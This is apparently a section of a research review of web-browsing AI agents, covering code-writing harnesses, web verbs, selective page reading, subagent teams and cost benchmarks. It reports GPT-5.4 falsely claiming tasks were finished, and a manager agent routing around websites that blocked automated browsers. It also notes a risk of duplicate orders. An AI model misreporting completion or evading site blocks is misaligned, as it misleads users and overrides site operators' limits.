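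For the Santa Barbara trip, one program could open a hotel site, enter the night of 12 March, read the first 20 prices and save them to a file. An agent that clicks would need many steps to do the same work and could make an error at each one.

Lu and colleagues found that the model often reported that it had finished when it hadn't. The harness therefore accepts "done" only after the model has written a checklist, run its final program in a fresh folder and judged from the logs and screenshots that the program succeeded. If the check fails, the agent has to continue. Long runs also overflowed the model's context, so the harness replaces the history with a summary every 20 steps.

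With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 100 steps, Webwright scored 60.1% on Odysseys, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4 in Jang and colleagues' harness. The model and the step limit were the same, so the harness must account for most of the gain. But Lu and colleagues changed at least four things that could each have helped:

- Larger actions let the agent do more before the limit.
- The check before finishing addresses GPT-5.4's habit of stopping early. Its average run grew from 64.4 to 76.1 steps, as one would expect if the check sent it back to work.
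- The summaries and saved files could help it keep track of what it had found.
- Code can select a button by its label in the page's structure, so the agent doesn't have to estimate where it is on a screenshot.

Lu and colleagues don't report results with any one of these removed, so each one's share of the gain is unknown. The larger actions may matter a great deal, given how much Opus 4.6 gained from extra steps alone. A 200-step run of GPT-5.4 in its ordinary harness would help separate the effect of fitting more work into a run from the effects of the other changes.

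On Online-Mind2Web, which has shorter tasks, Webwright with GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% of tasks overall: 96.2% of the easy ones, 88.1% of the medium ones and 76.6% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed fewer overall, 84.7%, but it completed 80.5% of the hard tasks, about three more than GPT-5.4.

Webwright's success still falls with length, by about 20 points from easy tasks to hard ones, compared with 47 for the agents Xue and colleagues tested in 2025. The newer model explains some of that improvement. The grading also differed. People graded the older runs, while a model graded Webwright's using screenshots the agent had chosen to save.

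Raising the step limit helped much less here than on Odysseys. Webwright reached about 82% within 50 steps, and the next 50 added only three or four points. GPT-5.4 needed 26 steps on average, so few of its runs came near the limit.

The check before finishing could leave the user with two orders if the agent places an order while developing the program and the final program places it again. Tests on Odysseys can't reveal this problem because its tasks mostly involve browsing and comparing.

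### Ready-made actions

A Webwright agent has to work out each site's menus and date pickers before it can write a program for them. Jiang and colleagues argue that websites should supply these programs, which they call web verbs. Each verb is typed, meaning it accepts a fixed kind of input and returns a fixed kind of output. A Google Maps verb, for example, takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. The agent uses the verb the same way whether the verb requests this information from the site's server or clicks through the page.

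One of their two examples is a request to furnish a home. The agent must find three candidates in each of seven categories, then choose one per category to get the highest total rating for at most $1,000. With verbs, the agent received prices and ratings as structured data and wrote a program that tried all 2,187 combinations. A browser agent without verbs picked items one at a time until it went over budget, then stopped, leaving some categories empty.

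The example is a good argument for writing the calculation as code but a weaker one for verbs, because an agent like Webwright's could collect the same prices from the pages and run the same calculation. Jiang and colleagues also built verbs for more than ten sites and report success on all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tried. They did not run a browser agent on the whole set for comparison, so the result doesn't show how many tasks needed verbs.

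The main advantage of a verb is that someone maintains it. If a hotel site redesigns its date picker, one developer repairs the verb for every agent. Lu and colleagues' system can similarly save a finished program as a reusable tool. They report that Qwen3.5-9B could choose the right tools and complete tasks on sites with more than five tools. They also warn that saved programs need upkeep and can fail without a visible error.

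Jiang and colleagues argue that verbs would still be useful if models became good at clicking, because a long series of clicks leaves more chances for small errors than a short program does. They accept that verbs will not cover the whole web, and propose starting with common operations such as search and checkout. Websites may have little reason to build verbs, just as they have little reason to build public programming interfaces today. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outside developers could write verbs that operate a site's ordinary pages, and that the site could replace the popular ones with official versions.

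That last reply is the least convincing when the problem is access. A site that blocks automated browsers would also block a verb that runs in one. Verbs can reduce errors of competence on every site that has them, but they reduce access failures only if the site's operator cooperates.

### Reading less of each page

Webwright's agent looks at a screenshot only when it requests one. Gaur and Lane propose selective reading as a general rule and call it signal-driven observation. They argue that agents fail on long tasks partly because the harness sends them the whole page after every action, even when nothing relevant has changed.

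In their design, the main model never sees the full page. A separate call to a model reads it and returns a short list of the elements that matter for the task, with their current values. The main model then plans several actions, and the browser carries them out one by one. After each action, a simple program checks for four signals:

- The page address has changed.
- A new menu, dialog box or similar element has appeared.
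- An action has failed.
- The page has changed by itself, for example because a cookie notice loaded.

If there is a signal, the separate model reads the page again and the main model makes a new plan. Otherwise, the next action runs without a model call. In Gaur and Lane's headphones example, 12 actions require six readings of the page.

Gaur and Lane have not measured the method's effect, but the related methods they cite shorten what the model reads. FocusAgent cuts page text by more than half on WebArena and a benchmark of office tasks, and Hierarchical Memory Tree shortens the context on WebArena by 72.7%. These figures measure only the amount of text, and an agent could read much less without completing more tasks. Some runs also remain long even when the context is short. In AgentFold, which Gaur and Lane also cite, about 20% of long tasks reached a limit of 100 turns although the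 context held only about 7,000 tokens.

Shortening the page may even hurt strong models. Gaur and Lane cite work by Enomoto and colleagues, who found that weaker models do best with a compact outline of the page, while stronger ones do better with the full HTML and time to reason. The closest test of selective memory is still the experiment by Chung and colleagues, in which a summary of the relevant history gave only modest gains.

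Signal-driven observation would also miss some of the most damaging cross-site errors. A hotel search for the wrong night triggers none of the four signals, and a price that changes inside an existing part of the page may not make the agent read the page again. Gaur and Lane acknowledge both weaknesses and suggest checking each form field against the planned value. That check would catch a typing error but not a wrong date in the plan itself.

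### Dividing a task among subagents

Jang and colleagues suggest subagents for wide tasks such as the stadium trip. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) tested this idea on Odysseys and three other benchmarks in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*. A manager model splits the task into subtasks and records which depend on others. Up to four subagents work at the same time, each on its own virtual computer. When one finishes, the manager reads its answer and last screenshots and can add, remove or rewrite the remaining subtasks. At the end, the manager combines the results into one answer.

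All subagents used Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights. The table compares one such agent working alone with a team managed by Opus 4.6. Times are medians per task.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162 | 110 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39 | 55 |
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 48.5% | 27 | 21 |
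| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 55.6% | 19 | 34 |

The team helped most on the longest tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it completed only about ten more of the 300 tasks, which could be chance, and took nearly twice as long. Koh and colleagues explain that most of those tasks have to be done in sequence, so little can run in parallel and the manager's calls add time. The Santa Barbara trip would have the same problem, since the hotel search has to wait for the flight. But on the stadium trip, four subagents could look for hotels in four cities at once.

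On Odysseys, the team still completed 32.0% with Qwen3.6-27B as its own manager, so a stronger model in charge does not explain the gain. More actions don't seem to explain it either. Koh and colleagues plotted success against the total number of actions by all subagents, and the single agent stopped improving much earlier than the team. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing from 100 extra steps in the step-budget test. The weaker models may be able to do many of the separate searches but not manage the whole task, which would explain why dividing the work helps them when more steps do not.

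However, the starting point of 8.5% is suspiciously low, because Qwen3.5-9B, an older and smaller model, scored 13.5% in Jang and colleagues' test. They had added a prompt asking for a summary because they found that Qwen3.5 models often ended a run without reporting their findings. If Koh and colleagues' single agent had no such prompt, some of the team's advantage could come from the manager's final answer. But the team also met more of the separate requirements, 62.3% on average compared with the single agent's 42.1%.

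In a test on 36 OSWorld tasks, letting the manager revise the plan raised the success rate much more than providing a fixed plan. A small Qwen model working under an Opus 4.6 manager completed 25.0% of the tasks without a plan and 27.8% with a plan that the manager could not change. When the manager could make up to ten planning calls, the rate rose to 58.3%, at an average cost of 46 cents. The sample is small and the tasks are on a desktop, but the result suggests that agents gain little from a written plan unless they update it with what they find.

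Replanning can also get around a blocked website. In one Odysseys task, a trip from London to Seoul, some hotel and flight searches were blocked, and the manager started new subtasks that took other approaches. A single agent can do the same, but doing so uses up its own steps and fills its own history.

### The cost of coordination

When subagents divide a task, they need information from each other's work. A subagent that finds a flight works on a separate computer, with its own tabs and logins, so the next subagent gets the arrival date only if the manager passes it on. Koh and colleagues point out that a later subagent often can't look up such details once the earlier subtask has ended.

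Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *AgentWebBench*, tested a stricter division of work. Each of 100 websites has its own agent, and the user's agent can get information only by choosing sites and questioning their agents. The paper compares this setup with an agent that can search all the sites through one central index. The sites are stored copies from 2022, 18.4 million pages in total, and the agents retrieve text rather than clicking, so the test leaves out page layouts, logins and blocks.

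In the table, the search columns give the share of relevant pages that appeared among the first five results. The question columns give the share of 53 questions answered correctly.

| Model | Search, central index | Search, site agents | Questions, central index | Questions, site agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
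| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.2% | 41.2% | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 29.9% | 18.9% | 15.1% |

Dividing access by website made search worse for every model, and far worse for the weakest. Results on the questions were mixed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that questions suit the divided system because an agent can follow up on what it has learned, but Gemini's advantage was only four questions. Gemini also scored 67.9% in a third set-up, in which it chose the websites and then searched them directly, so conversing with the site agents did not improve its accuracy.

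Both the user's agent and the site agents caused failures. For search tasks, Zhong and colleagues blamed the user's agent if it never contacted a site that held a relevant page, and the site agents otherwise. By this rule, the user's agent caused 60% of the failures for Qwen3-4B but 31% for Gemini. For question-answering tasks, they used a model to assign blame, and it attributed 94% of Gemini's wrong answers to the user's agent. One question asked what plays the role of the Form of the Good in Plato's analogy of the sun. The agents for Wikipedia and Britannica both explained that light lets the eye see, but the user's agent answered "The Sun" instead of "Light".

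Better results also took more communication. On most of the tasks, Gemini did better than Qwen3-4B but contacted more sites and sent more requests, and a smaller share of its requests was valid. Asking more sites makes an agent less likely to miss information, but it takes more time and money and may return answers the agent doesn't need.

### Scores, time and cost

Several of these set-ups have results on Odysseys, which allows a rough comparison.

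| Agent | Perfect rate on Odysseys |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 200 steps | 76.5% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with Webwright, 100 steps | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 steps | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B team with Opus 4.6 as manager | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4, 100 steps | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B alone | 8.5% |

Salakhutdinov (2026), one of the creators of Odysseys, announced that Webwright took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard in May 2026. The simplest remedy produced the highest figure in the table, although it also used twice the step budget. A team of small agents did about as well as GPT-5.4 working alone, but it was slow, taking a median of 110 minutes per task.

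Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) compares the models of autumn 2026 on 180 long tasks on live websites. The scores are averages from a weighted rubric, so they resemble Odysseys' rubric score and can be much higher than the share of tasks with a perfect score. Costs cover the model only, and times are medians.

| Model and thinking effort | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes |
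|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 81.3 | $1.92 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 77.9 | $10.77 | 8.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, high | 76.7 | $1.89 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 75.0 | $2.35 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 74.7 | $0.75 | 4.6 |
| Browser Use's own agent | 72.9 | $0.11 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 72.0 | $5.19 | 17.2 |

The seller of one of the agents ran this test, and its own agent used a different harness from the others. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly 100 times as much per task as Browser Use's agent and scored five points higher. Step counts are a poor guide to what a user pays. A 100-step Odysseys run with Opus 4.6 cost about $2.50, while Webwright's much shorter runs on Online-Mind2Web cost $2.37 with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 took fewer steps than GPT-5.4 but cost more because of its higher price per token.

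The same comparison also tests letting the model think longer before it acts. GPT-6 Sol scored 63.3 at low effort, 74.4 at medium and 79.4 at high, while the cost rose from 44 cents to $1.86. At the maximum setting, its score fell to 71.5, the cost reached $4.71 and the median time was about 22 minutes. A time limit could be one reason for the drop, since an earlier Browser Use test stopped every run after 30 minutes.
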